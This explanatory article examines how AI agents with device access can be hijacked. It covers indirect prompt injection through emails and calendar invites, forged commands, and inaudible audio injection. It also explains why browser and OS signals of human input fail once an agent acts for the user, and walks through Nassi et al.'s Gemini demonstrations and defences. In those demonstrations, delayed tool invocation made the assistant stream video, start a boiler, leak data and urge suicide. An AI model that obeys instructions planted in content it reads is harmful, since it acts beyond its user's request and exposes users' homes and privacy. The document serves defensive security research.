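# AI agents made to operate devices, cameras, microphones and screens in the user's name

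## What the risk is and who can exploit it

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to other software so that it can act as well as answer. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" rather than following a fixed script. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send this email", "take a screenshot" or "turn on the light". In one test scenario from *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), a smart-home agent can set the thermostat, schedule the porch lights, fetch the picture from a camera and unlock a door.

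Tools like these control sensors that record the surroundings (a camera, a microphone), actuators that change them (a lock, a boiler, a motor), and displays that show or play something to the user. Whoever sets up the agent grants it access to these devices, often permanently. The risk is that an attacker who can steer the agent will use that access to turn on the camera, heat an empty flat or put a false warning on the screen. The device receives what looks like an ordinary request from its owner.

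### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so an agent acts by writing text that another program carries out. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this process as a loop in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. The model receives a context made up of the task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. It then produces either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the details (device: boiler; state: on). A controlling program, the orchestration layer, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model uses the updated context to produce the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

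The function runs with the user's permissions. In its own products, Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". With "always allow", the user grants access once and the agent uses it from then on without asking. Dong and colleagues point out that such settings determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not for what purpose, with what data or towards what destination. Their experiments concern private details that end up in tool calls, but the same gap exists for a camera. A user who allows her agent to start video calls is thinking of the calls she wants, but the permission also covers others.

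Whether the agent keeps to those depends on its context. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes an application that sends the model *f* a prompt *p* and gets back *f(p)*, where *p* is an instruction and some outside data joined end to end. Because the model receives both as one string, no boundary stops it from treating a sentence in the data as an instruction if it reads like one.

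Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training it to favour genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy", an older security term for a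 program with legitimate powers that someone who lacks them tricks into using on their behalf.

### Three ways in

The best-known attack is to place instructions in content such as an email, an invitation or a web page, and wait for the agent to read them. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this in *Not what you've signed up for*, and noted that people had until then assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it agent hijacking when the injected text leads an agent into harmful actions.

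An attacker first needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. For email and calendars, this takes little more than the victim's address. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's assistant through calendar invitations. They assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address and has no expertise in attacking machine-learning systems, and they estimate that a computer science graduate with a laptop could prepare such an attack in less than a day. The possible attackers they list include a burglar who wants a window open, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where somebody is. A calendar that rejects invitations from strangers will still accept them from a boss or spouse. The attack also depends on the victim, whose agent must read the planted text and have access to a tool worth misusing.

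A second route is the forged command, an order sent straight to an agent by a program that poses as the user or as the agent's own interface. This attack does not require the model to mistake data for instructions, because the order arrives where the user's orders arrive. Desktop systems do little to prevent one program from sending messages to another. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) observes that Windows, macOS and Linux treat application programs as trusted and concentrate on protecting the platform itself.

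The attacker needs code running on the victim's machine, plus whatever password or key the agent's interface demands. In *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, Luz (2026) found that a web page open in the victim's browser could meet both requirements for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Because the browser runs on the same machine, OpenClaw treated the page's connection as coming from a local tool. The attack worked only if the victim visited the page and had protected the assistant with a password that the page's code could guess. Luz works for Oasis Security, which sells access controls for agents and so gains from alarm about their security, but OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within a day.

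Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related flaw in Google's Chrome browser. An extension with basic permissions could insert its own code into the panel of the built-in Gemini assistant and so gain the panel's ability to use the camera and microphone and take screenshots. The victim had to install the extension first and then open the panel. Google issued a fix in January 2026.

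The remaining route is through the device's sensors. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who doesn't know how the agent works internally and can only make sounds near the device. Nobody has to open a document for this attack to reach the agent, because the microphone picks up whatever sound is nearby. The attacker's spoken instruction can be above the range of human hearing, sound like noise, or be in a language the user does not speak. This is also prompt injection, but the attacker needs a source of sound within range during the short time when the agent is listening to its user. In most of their tests, Liu and colleagues recorded which tools a model tried to call in a sealed-off environment, and they caution that a real product might not carry out the same action.

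Pictures can also carry instructions, and for a robot, so can objects. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that sense and move, notes that an attacker can alter a system's decisions with a deliberately constructed physical input, even without access to the model's parameters. The attacker does need to get that input in front of the camera.

### What an attacker can bring about

An attacker who steers an agent can change the user's surroundings (heating, locks, motors), invade privacy (camera, microphone, screen capture), or alter what the user sees and hears (pop-ups, speech, doctored screens). Altering the display can help the attacker do the other two, even though it may look the mildest, because a false message may persuade the user to approve something or type a password. Unit 42 demonstrated a phishing page inside the hijacked Gemini panel, which people have reason to trust because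 it is part of the browser.

Nassi and colleagues scored the possible outcomes on separate scales, and their scores show that how easily an outcome can be reversed is a poor measure of its harm. A live video stream of the user counts as minor operationally, because ending a call takes no special effort, but critical for privacy. An opened window is also easy to close, but it counts as severe for safety because a burglar may climb in before anyone closes it. A boiler switched on in an empty home can run for hours or days before the owner finds out.

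Harm done through a device is often harder to undo than the deletion of a file, which can often be restored from a recycle bin or a backup. A burgled room can't be restored that way, and turning off a motor doesn't repair whatever it struck. Once a copy of a recording has left the device, no command on the device can retrieve it, and the people recorded may never have given the agent any permission. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, lists harms that employers' smart cameras cause even without hijacking, including unauthorized sharing and data that remains after the job ends.

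The contrast is one of degree. A deleted file without a backup is gone for good, and a stolen email can't be recovered any more than a stolen video can. Some physical effects come from software settings and are easy to reverse once somebody notices them. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, describe an email that leads an agent to lower a robot joint's configured rotation limit from 320 to 40 degrees. One edit restores the limit, but until somebody makes it, the arm's movement is restricted in every later task. It is still unclear how well agents can reverse unwanted actions in general. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked industry and researchers about the state of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations".

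### An invented example, step by step

Suppose Ana has an agent on her laptop with access to her mail and her video-calling program. Months ago she allowed that program to use the camera. A stranger wants to see inside her flat.

1. The stranger sends Ana an email about a parcel. Below the ordinary text he adds lines meant for an assistant, telling it to join a meeting at a certain link. *Check:* the mail service could filter the message out, or the agent's software could refuse to open mail from unknown senders.

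2. Ana asks the agent to summarise the message. The agent calls its mail tool, and the stranger's text enters the context beside her request. *Check:* the software could now withdraw the riskier tools. David C passes on a simple rule: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The stranger has no right to start calls on Ana's laptop, so an agent reading his mail would have none either.

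3. The model treats the added lines as the next step of its task and produces a tool call that opens the link. *Check:* a model trained to resist injection might ignore the lines. It might also not, and the stranger can reword them and try again.

4. The orchestration layer receives the tool call. *Check:* it could compare the call with the request. A summary requires no meeting, and the address of this one came from the message, not from Ana. Dong and colleagues argue for inspecting the details of a call before it runs. Fixed rules can do part of this work, which spares the check from the confusion that has just misled the model.

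5. *Check:* the agent could ask Ana to confirm that she wants to join. This is a good defence if she reads the question, though Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, as a last resort, because it leaves the work of prevention to the user.

6. The video program opens and requests the camera. The operating system finds the permission Ana gave months ago and switches the camera on. *Check:* the system could demand evidence that a person has just acted, and not merely that the program has permission.

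7. The stranger sees the room. The summary of the parcel message appears on screen as well, just as Ana asked. *Check:* a camera light, a visible call window or a notice from the agent would let her hang up. That shortens the recording but does not erase it.

Several of these checks would not help if the attack came by another route. If a program on the laptop posed as Ana and ordered the call, there would be no suspicious email to filter, no outsider's text to trigger the loss of privileges, and no mismatch between the order and the apparent request. The confirmation, the camera permission and the warning light would remain. Even the confirmation is uncertain, because Luz found that in OpenClaw an intruder who had logged in could also change the rules on which commands need approval.

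### Mistakes, misuse and ordinary malware

An agent can do harm without an attacker. Sun and Zhang give the example of a robot arm whose user asks it to wipe a power strip. It uses a wet cloth because it fails to recognise a visible hazard. Anthropic distinguishes this kind of failure, in which an agent misreads what its user wants, from prompt injection, and NIST likewise separates attacks from harmful behaviour by uncompromised models in its request. The two problems need different remedies. An agent that asks when it is unsure will make fewer honest mistakes, but a forged command gives it no reason to ask. Telling the two apart afterwards requires a record of what the agent read and who gave it orders, since a camera turned on by mistake looks the same as one turned on by an attacker.

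The risk also excludes cases where the user is the wrongdoer. A person who uses retained access to harass a former partner is one case in the smart-home scenario with the unlockable door. The agent there obeys the person it is supposed to obey, so the question is whether it should refuse.

Ordinary malware is harder to distinguish from the risk that agents add. A spying program that gets its own access to the camera would work just as well on a computer without an agent. By this test, the more than 1,000 malicious add-ons that researchers found in OpenClaw's marketplace were largely conventional malware. Luz describes them as fake plugins, delivered through the marketplace, that installed password stealers and backdoors. The Chrome extension did depend on the assistant, because it had no camera access until it took over the assistant's panel.

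Forged commands generally involve both a risk shared with other software and one specific to agents. NIST's request sets aside faulty authentication as a shared risk, and OpenClaw's flaw was of that kind. The new element was the single program behind the login, which already held the user's messages, files and connected devices and was built to act on them when told. A better model would not have fixed the login flaw. The stranger's email to Ana was a different problem, which a better login would not have stopped.

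## How operating systems and browsers decide that a person acted

The operating system switched on Ana's camera for the stranger's call because the video program had permission to use it. The permission check worked as designed and still let the stranger see the room. This is called the confused-deputy problem, a name that comes from an incident almost fifty years ago.

### The confused deputy

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true" account of events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the language people used, and Tymshare gave it permission to write to its own directory so it could store them there.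 The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write in the directory with the bills, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could have refused the billing file by name, but somebody would then have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. Patching the operating system's rules only made them longer. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they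 contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He explains the failure by saying that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare gave it authority for the statistics and the customer gave it authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission, and it did, whichever of the two it was acting for.

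Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file has no token for it, so can't make the compiler write to it. Tymshare had first tried a simpler fix, a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

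An agent is a harder case than the compiler. The compiler kept the customer's file name separate from its own and lacked only a way to pass that distinction on, but a language model doesn't reliably separate Ana's request from the stranger's email. Separate tokens for Ana and the stranger would help only if something outside the model determined which one applied.

Before allowing some actions, browsers and operating systems check for permission and also look for signs that a person has just clicked, typed or touched the screen. Most of these checks for human input are older than today's agents, and their designers were mainly worried about badly behaved web pages and malware.

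### Trusted events in the browser

When someone clicks on a web page, the browser creates an event, a record of what happened and where, and passes it to the page's code. Scripts in the page can create events too, and a property called isTrusted distinguishes the two kinds. Buchanan (2015) explained in *Intent to Implement and Ship* that Chrome's developers wanted the property so that an extension called Password Alert could distinguish the user's events from those created by scripts in the page.

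The isTrusted flag can be true even when no user action generated the event, although Buchanan's summary limits it to events that a user action generated. After a discussion with other developers, van Kesteren (2016), an editor of the relevant standard, concluded that "basically any" event the browser dispatches is trusted, with the notable exception of clicks that a script makes by calling click(). According to the reference page copied in nodejs.cn's *Event*, events can be trusted even when a script causes them, for example by moving the cursor into a text box. The people involved had already disagreed about the flag's purpose in a 2014 exchange on the bug tracker of the W3C, the web's main standards body. Van Kesteren remembered the flag as a guarantee of user input, then asked whether he was misremembering. Another participant had hoped it would expose clicks made by add-ons and injected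 scripts.

The flag that marks an event as trusted doesn't prove that a person acted, because programs that control the browser from outside can also produce trusted events. One such program is Puppeteer, a library maintained by Chrome's automation team. Its documentation defines trusted events as those "generated by users interacting with the page", then explains that all input sent through Puppeteer is trusted too. Puppeteer also produces the accompanying events, such as the press and release of the mouse button before a click, so a website can't detect the automation by checking whether they are missing. A click that a script creates inside the page is untrusted. The flag therefore distinguishes events created by page scripts from input handled by the browser, which can come from either a person or software.

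Developers use browser automation to test websites, and a test is of little use if the site behaves differently for the tester than for a customer. WebDriver, the W3C's 2018 standard for such automation, therefore defines virtual keyboards, mice, pens and touchscreens, and is designed to mimic an actual input device "as closely as possible". For example, a key press takes two steps, down and up, and a mouse movement can pass through intermediate positions instead of jumping to its target.

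Many agents control the browser through an automation interface. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes one called WebVoyager, which clicks and types in a real browser through the testing tool Selenium. When an agent clicks through such an interface, the website receives an event flagged as trusted. Checking the flag is still worthwhile because it can catch a click forged by a script, and researchers have used such a click against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

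Websites have one direct sign of automation, the navigator.webdriver property, which a draft of the W3C's WebDriver standard (2017) defines as true while WebDriver controls the browser. The property applies to the whole browser, so it doesn't show whether a particular click came from the software or from a person using the same window. It also doesn't cover an agent that works through another channel, such as an extension. The 2018 standard strongly suggests that browser makers leave WebDriver off in public versions, and recommends a visible sign when it is on. Those precautions are based on the assumption that automation is unusual on an ordinary person's computer, which is no longer true once that person installs an agent.

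### User activation

Under the HTML standard, maintained by a group of browser makers called WHATWG, some functions require user activation in addition to permission. User activation is a record that the user has interacted with the page. According to WHATWG's *User interaction*, the requirement is meant to stop pages from abusing functions that could annoy people, such as opening pop-ups or vibrating a phone. In *Making user activation consistent across APIs*, Ahmed and Medley describe it more broadly as protection against malicious scripts.

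The two main forms of activation are sticky and transient. Sticky activation begins with the first qualifying interaction and lasts as long as the page does. Transient activation, which some functions require, expires a short time after the last qualifying interaction. The browser maker chooses the limit, which in Chrome was five seconds when Eric (2020), who writes about browser internals, last checked in June 2025. Some functions also use up the activation. For example, a page that opens a pop-up needs a new click before it can open another.

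The browser counts only deliberate interactions as user activation. MDN's *Sticky activation*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, includes key presses other than Escape and browser shortcuts, and excludes mouse movements and scrolling because people don't necessarily intend them as interaction with the page. The event must also be trusted, a condition that Nguyen (2023) quotes in a bug report for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. An agent's click through the automation interface is trusted, so it can activate the page just as the user's click would.

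Software can also set activation directly, without a click. In the debugging protocol that Deno documents, a controlling program can mark a piece of code to be "treated as initiated by user in the UI". A WebKit test runs code with and without a similar option, and only the code with the option counts as running in a user gesture. These are developer tools, and their existence doesn't show that any agent on sale uses them.

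Activation is weak evidence of intention even when no agent is involved. The browser remembers when the user clicked, and a page can use that click for something unrelated, such as opening a pop-up when the user pressed "play". Eric calls activation a "weak protection" and notes that it sometimes grants unwanted privileges and sometimes blocks actions the user wanted.

### Cameras, microphones and the screen

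A website must get the user's permission to use the camera or microphone. How long the permission lasts depends on the browser and the user's choice. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, criticises websites for assuming that browsers would store it permanently, which only one browser did. If the browser has stored the permission for a video-calling site, it can turn the camera on again without asking, even when an agent opens the site.

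Sharing the screen has stricter rules, because a screen can show anything the user has open. First, the page needs transient activation, meaning a recent user gesture, or the request must fail, according to the rule beaufort.francois (2023) quotes in a bug report. Mozilla's *Screen selection broken using WebAPI with Firefox 93+* explains that the gesture provides "some evidence" that the user is engaged with the page. Second, under W3C's *Screen Capture*, the browser must let the user choose what to share every time, and the page can't narrow the choices. Third, the browser must not store the permission as granted. Yasskin (2020) takes this to mean that every request either prompts the user or fails.

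The picker comes closer to recording an intention than a bare click does, because the user must select a particular tab, window or screen. An agent that can operate the browser's own dialogs, such as one that can click anywhere on the desktop, weakens this protection because it could both supply the gesture and choose the screen. Alon (2025) announced in *Web-Facing Change PSA* that from version 139 of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, pressing "share" would both approve sharing and give transient activation.

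These rules apply to web pages, not to programs that drive the browser. Through WebDriver, such a program can capture an image of the visible page without showing a picker or requiring user activation. It can also accept a page's "Are you sure?" box, just as if the user had clicked OK. A website that shows such a box before completing a purchase or unlocking a door therefore can't be sure that a person read it.

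### Windows, macOS and Android

Operating systems, like browsers, have to distinguish a person's input from a program's, because one program can send clicks and keystrokes to another. This synthetic input has long had legitimate uses, including testing and tools for disabled people. The rules that govern it grew out of a series of attacks.

Windows programs communicate through messages such as "the mouse button went down". In 2002 any program could send them to any window on the same desktop, and the receiving program had no reliable way to identify the sender. The security researcher Kristin Paget showed that an ordinary program could exploit this to make a more privileged one, such as a virus scanner, run the attacker's code. She called it a shatter attack. Microsoft fixed the message she had used, but argued that the underlying flaw was in privileged services that opened windows on the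 user's desktop.

Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, moved system services out of the user's session and gave each running program an integrity level. A program can send synthetic input only to programs at its own level or below. This stops ordinary software from clicking inside an administrator's tool. But most programs a user starts, including her mail, video calls and agent, run at the same medium level, so the rule doesn't stop the agent from operating the others. Windows lets a program check whether an input came from hardware or software, but doesn't require the program to treat the two differently.

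On a Mac, the user must give a program the Accessibility permission before it can control other programs. Camera, microphone and screen recording need their own permissions. To stop malware from clicking "Allow" on the permission dialogs, Apple made macOS reject synthetic (software-generated) clicks on them. In 2018 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle found by accident that the filter missed two presses of the mouse button without a release. The system converted the second press into a release and accepted the pair as a genuine click. A year later he found that Apple had exempted some older applications from this restriction and didn't check them thoroughly enough to detect tampering with their add-ons.

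Apple could repair both faults, but an agent with the Accessibility permission would still not need camera permission to turn on the camera. It can press "Join" in a calling program that already has camera permission, and macOS will check that program's permission rather than the agent's. Like Tymshare's compiler, the calling program then uses its own permission on behalf of something that lacks it.

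Android normally stops apps from reading or tapping one another's screens. The main exception is an accessibility service, which can do both on the user's behalf. It is meant for people who can't see or use a touchscreen, and the user has to turn it on in the settings. In *Cloak and Dagger* (2017), Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues showed how an app could trick users into doing so. The app covered the settings screen with something harmless, and people turned on the service while they thought they were tapping through a tutorial. It could cover the screen because Android then automatically gave apps from Google's store permission to draw over other apps. None of the 20 people in the researchers' user study noticed the attack.

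Unlike Wardle's fake clicks, which passed as real, every tap in that study came from a human finger, but the taps still didn't express what the person wanted. Later versions of Android make it harder to disguise what a user is tapping by blocking many touches that pass through another app's overlay. They still let accessibility services tap for the user, because these services are designed to do that, and an agent that uses one can operate other apps in the same way.

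### Permission from a gesture

A more ambitious design tried to treat the user's gesture as permission. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues criticised the two usual methods: permission lists at installation, which give an app more access than it needs, and prompts, which interrupt people until they stop reading them. They argued that a person who presses a camera button has already shown that she wants a picture, so the system shouldn't have to ask her.

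In their system, the operating system owns the camera button. The app can place the button in its window but can't alter its meaning, hide it or press it. When the user presses it, the operating system gives the app access to the camera for that purpose. The permission is narrow because it comes from a specific action in a specific place, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate question.

The design depends on "authentic" interaction, so it must prevent an app from generating the press itself, as Wardle's code did, or disguising the button, as *Cloak and Dagger* did. An agent can press the button without breaking either protection, but the press then no longer shows that the user acted. If the system rejects the press as synthetic, the user can't delegate the task. If it accepts the press as hers, it infers her wish from the output of a model that may have just read a stranger's email.

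A compromise would let only the person press the button. Ana's agent could open the meeting and fill in her name, and she would press the camera button herself. That works for a video call, since she has to be present anyway, but not for a boiler that an agent should switch on an hour before she gets home.

### Trust zones in browsers with agents

Another approach is to ask what could have influenced the agent instead of who clicked. Trail of Bits' 2026 analysis *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* applies this approach to browsers with built-in agents. It divides the system into four trust zones: the chat, which holds the agent's working context; the outside servers that run the model; the websites the user visits, each a zone of its own; and the wider internet, including pages an attacker controls.

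Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally prevents a script from one origin (roughly, one site's address) from reading another site's data. An agent can carry information across that boundary because it reads both sites in the same chat and often uses the login cookies stored in the browser. A website that receives those cookies treats the agent's request as coming from the user.

Trail of Bits sorts the resulting flows into four classes of violation:

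- INJECTION brings untrusted text from the outside into the chat.
- CTX_IN brings private data from a website into the chat.
- REV_CTX_IN goes the other way and uses the chat to change something on a website or in the browser, such as the account the user is logged into.
- CTX_OUT sends data from the chat to the outside, for instance in a web request.

The classes matter most in combination. Injection alone can put a false statement in the agent's answer. Injection with REV_CTX_IN let Trail of Bits silently log a user into the attacker's account, where she might enter private information. Injection, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT together can let an attacker steal data from a site where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers it tested, because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check how common each flaw is. Anyone can still apply the classification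 to an agent's list of tools, because it doesn't depend on those results.

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could make any request. If it held one origin, the agent could make requests only to that origin. If it held two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could determine which origin had influenced the model's output. This would address Hardy's confused deputy problem by blocking requests whenever the agent might be acting for more than one origin.

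This policy would severely restrict agents. An agent that had opened one shop's page, for example, could not visit a second shop to compare prices. Trail of Bits says the policy could be flexible and efficient if well designed, but that it needs more research. It also concedes that a simpler measure, running the agent's tools without the user's logins, removes much of the convenience that people want from these browsers.

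The proposed rule also has a gap, because it would allow attacks that involve only one origin. For example, the company hijacked an agent through an Instagram direct message, and the agent could send the stolen data back through the chat. A smart-home page that displays visitors' messages would have the same weakness, because the messages and the lock controls would share an origin. For tools that control a device without a web request, somebody would have to decide what counts as an origin.

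### The path of an action and the purpose behind it

Except for Trail of Bits' proposal, the checks so far concern the path by which an action arrived, or a consent given earlier.

| Signal | What it proves | Effect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| isTrusted flag | The event came from the browser's own handling, not from a script's imitation | Input through the automation interface carries the flag |
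| User activation | The page received a qualifying input, recently if the activation is transient | The agent's click counts, and debugging tools can set the state without a click |
| navigator.webdriver | WebDriver controls the browser | It is the same for wanted and unwanted actions, and misses agents that use other channels |
| Stored camera or microphone permission | Someone once allowed this site or program to use the device | The agent can use the permission without a new question |
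| Screen-capture picker | Someone chose what to share on this occasion | An agent that can operate the picker makes the choice, and WebDriver can photograph pages without it |
| Windows integrity level | The sender's level is at least as high as the receiver's | The agent can operate most of the user's ordinary programs |
| macOS Accessibility permission | The user allowed this program to control others | The agent can press buttons in a program that has camera access |
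| Android accessibility service | Someone turned the service on | The agent can read the screen and tap in other apps |
| System-owned button | A person pressed this button for this purpose, provided the press is authentic | The system must refuse the agent's press or treat it as the person's |

These signals are still useful when an agent is present. They stop a web page from forging a click or an ordinary program from taking over an administrator's tool, and agents don't make those attacks any less common. But the signals have always been indirect evidence of what a person wanted. When trusted clicks usually came from a person's hand, a click was a reasonable guide to intent, and the exceptions were rare enough to treat as bugs.

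A defender of the current rules can also reply that the user asked for the delegation. If Ana tells her agent to join her three o'clock meeting, its click on "Join" expresses her wish, and a browser that rejected the click would block what she asked for. People who can't use a mouse have relied on synthetic input for decades. A rule that accepted only physical input would shut them out to enforce a distinction that has nothing to do with consent.

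This reply is right about synthetic input in general, but not about everything an agent does. A person who uses a switch or a voice command to click a button has chosen that button, and their software passes the choice on. Ana chose a task, but the agent chooses which buttons to click, partly based on text that other people wrote. Her consent covers the steps that serve the task. She consented to the click that joins her three o'clock meeting but not to the one that joins the stranger's meeting, though both follow the same path under the same permissions.

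Labelling an agent's clicks would therefore solve only part of the problem, since both clicks would have the same label. A label would still let a website or an operating system reserve some actions for people, and it would leave a record for anyone investigating afterwards. Giving the agent its own account or workspace goes further, because the system could then grant it fewer permissions than its user has. But telling the two meetings apart would also require knowing what Ana had asked for and where the meeting's address came from, and none of the signals in the table provides that information.

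## Demonstrations in which text read by the assistant sets off the action

By February 2025, Nassi and colleagues had used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant take actions its user hadn't requested. They put instructions in the title of an invitation, asked Gemini about upcoming appointments and thanked it for the answer. The phone then opened Zoom and streamed video of its user to the attacker's meeting. Other invitations started a boiler, opened windows and deleted appointments. The researchers used only their own accounts, but they tested the same products Google's customers were using at the time.

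### From a calendar entry to a boiler

The tests covered Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, which by then also ran on Gemini. In all three, a language model called the orchestrator responds to the user, plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents with their own tools. One agent reads and edits the calendar and another handles email. On a phone, agents also operate Google Home devices and open other apps.

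Google had built two barriers into this design. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, so the calendar agent can't call the home agent. Each agent also keeps its working context private and passes only its result to the orchestrator. But when the user asks what's on this week, the calendar agent's result is a list of event titles, and anyone who sends an invitation writes its title. The attacker's text therefore reaches the orchestrator as part of that result, and the orchestrator can start the home agent.

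The planted text instructed the assistant to wait until the user said something like "thanks" before using Google Home to operate the boiler. This trick, known as delayed tool invocation, got around Google's safeguards against one agent automatically setting off another. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated it on Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later.

Suppose the user asks for her appointments. Gemini reads and lists the titles but does not operate any device. She then says "thanks", a new message that contains no calendar data. The orchestrator works from the whole conversation, which now includes an order from one of the titles that seems to apply, so it calls the home agent. Anyone who examined only this last exchange would see the user speak and the orchestrator call a tool it is allowed to use, as happens when she really does ask for the boiler.

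The delay works because people thank an assistant without meaning to approve anything. Almost any reply, not just "thanks", would trigger the invitations that deleted appointments or produced abuse. In one example from Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, the user answered "no", and a video call began.

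Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. It works only if the victim asks the assistant about her calendar or email, which many people do several times a day.

### In the flat

The researchers demonstrated the home attacks in a new flat in Tel Aviv. According to Wired, the lights went out, the boiler came on, and smart shutters over four windows rolled up. Nassi and colleagues describe raising the shutters as opening the windows. A raised shutter lets a stranger look in or photograph the people inside, which supports the paper's "critical" rating for privacy. Whether a burglar could also climb in depends on the window behind it.

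Google had limited Gemini's control over some home devices. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the company's list of devices the assistant could control, which included lights, heating, window coverings, televisions and washing machines. For some actions on locks, doors, gates, garage doors and cameras, Gemini would only give the user a link to the Google Home app. Willison expected security researchers to have "a lot of fun" with the feature. Nassi and colleagues mention that a burglar might want to unlock doors, but none of their demonstrations unlocks one. If Google enforces such a limit outside the model, text the model reads cannot override it.

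### From the assistant to other apps

The video call shows how an assistant on a phone can use a camera through another program. On Android, Gemini's utilities agent can open apps and web addresses. Opening the address of a Zoom meeting launches the Zoom app, which has its own permission to use the camera. The attacker therefore gains the powers of the apps that Gemini can open, in addition to Gemini's own. Nassi and colleagues say these attacks on Gemini work only on Android, because they rely on Android's permissions for launching apps, but the same weakness exists on a Mac.

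The researchers also used the phone's browser in their attacks. When Gemini opened a page on their server, the server received the phone's IP address, which they could use to estimate the user's location. Another page started downloading a file to the phone. Because a web address can carry text, the researchers also had Gemini add private information to an address before opening it. They obtained the titles of six meetings this way and, in another test, the subject of an email.

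Some attacks needed no other app, because the harm was in what the assistant said. Google Assistant read out a false diagnosis, told the user that it and their family hated them, and urged suicide. In a milder case, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and supplied a link. The researchers argue that people may trust such a link more than one in an email because it comes from Google's assistant. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

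Deleting appointments was simpler than operating the home because the calendar agent that retrieved the attacker's text could also delete events, so the attack didn't have to reach another agent. Gemini deleted a random event from the user's schedule, and the researchers also made it add events.

The paper refers to 14 demonstrated attacks but describes only 11 as carried out. Of the other three, phishing is an extension of the Kickstarter result, and a worm that would spread from one user's contacts to the next is an extension of the email theft. For the third, disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory, the paper relies on Rehberger's earlier work.

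### How the researchers scored the risk

To compare the 14 threats, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for rating security risks in cars. A threat's impact is its worst score on four scales: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, where a higher mark means an easier attack. A table then combines impact and likelihood into a level of risk.

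Almost all the threats get the same six marks:

- equipment: an ordinary laptop (3)
- expertise: that of a computer science graduate (2)
- window of opportunity: any time (3)
- knowledge: the victim's email address (2)
- preparation: less than a day (3)
- action by the victim: a common request, such as asking about emails (2)

The average is 2.5, and the method rates 2.4 or higher as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim must also type in her details.

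| Risk | Carried out in the paper | Not carried out in the paper | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video; taking email data | Worm | Medium |
| Very high | Taking meeting titles | Phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive speech; boiler; lights; locating the user | | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting events; downloading a file | | Very low |
| Low | | Disinformation through stored memory | Very low |

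The paper's main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list puts ten of 14, or 71%, in that range. Without the three threats that the researchers did not carry out, the share is eight of 11, or 73%. The small error does not affect the conclusion.

"Very likely" here means that many people could try the attack, with few resources and at almost any time. All six marks describe how easy the attack is to attempt, and none measures how often Gemini obeyed the planted text. An attack that failed nine times in ten would therefore get the same score as one that always worked.

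The researchers then scored the threats again on the assumption that the assistant had five defences:

- The contexts of different agents stay separate.
- Fixed rules look for abnormal input and output, such as an attempt to call an agent from inside a calendar title.
- The software works out what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ.
- After the assistant has read outside data, it can't start other agents unless the user confirms.
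- The assistant can't run a chain of agents or tools in response to a single request.

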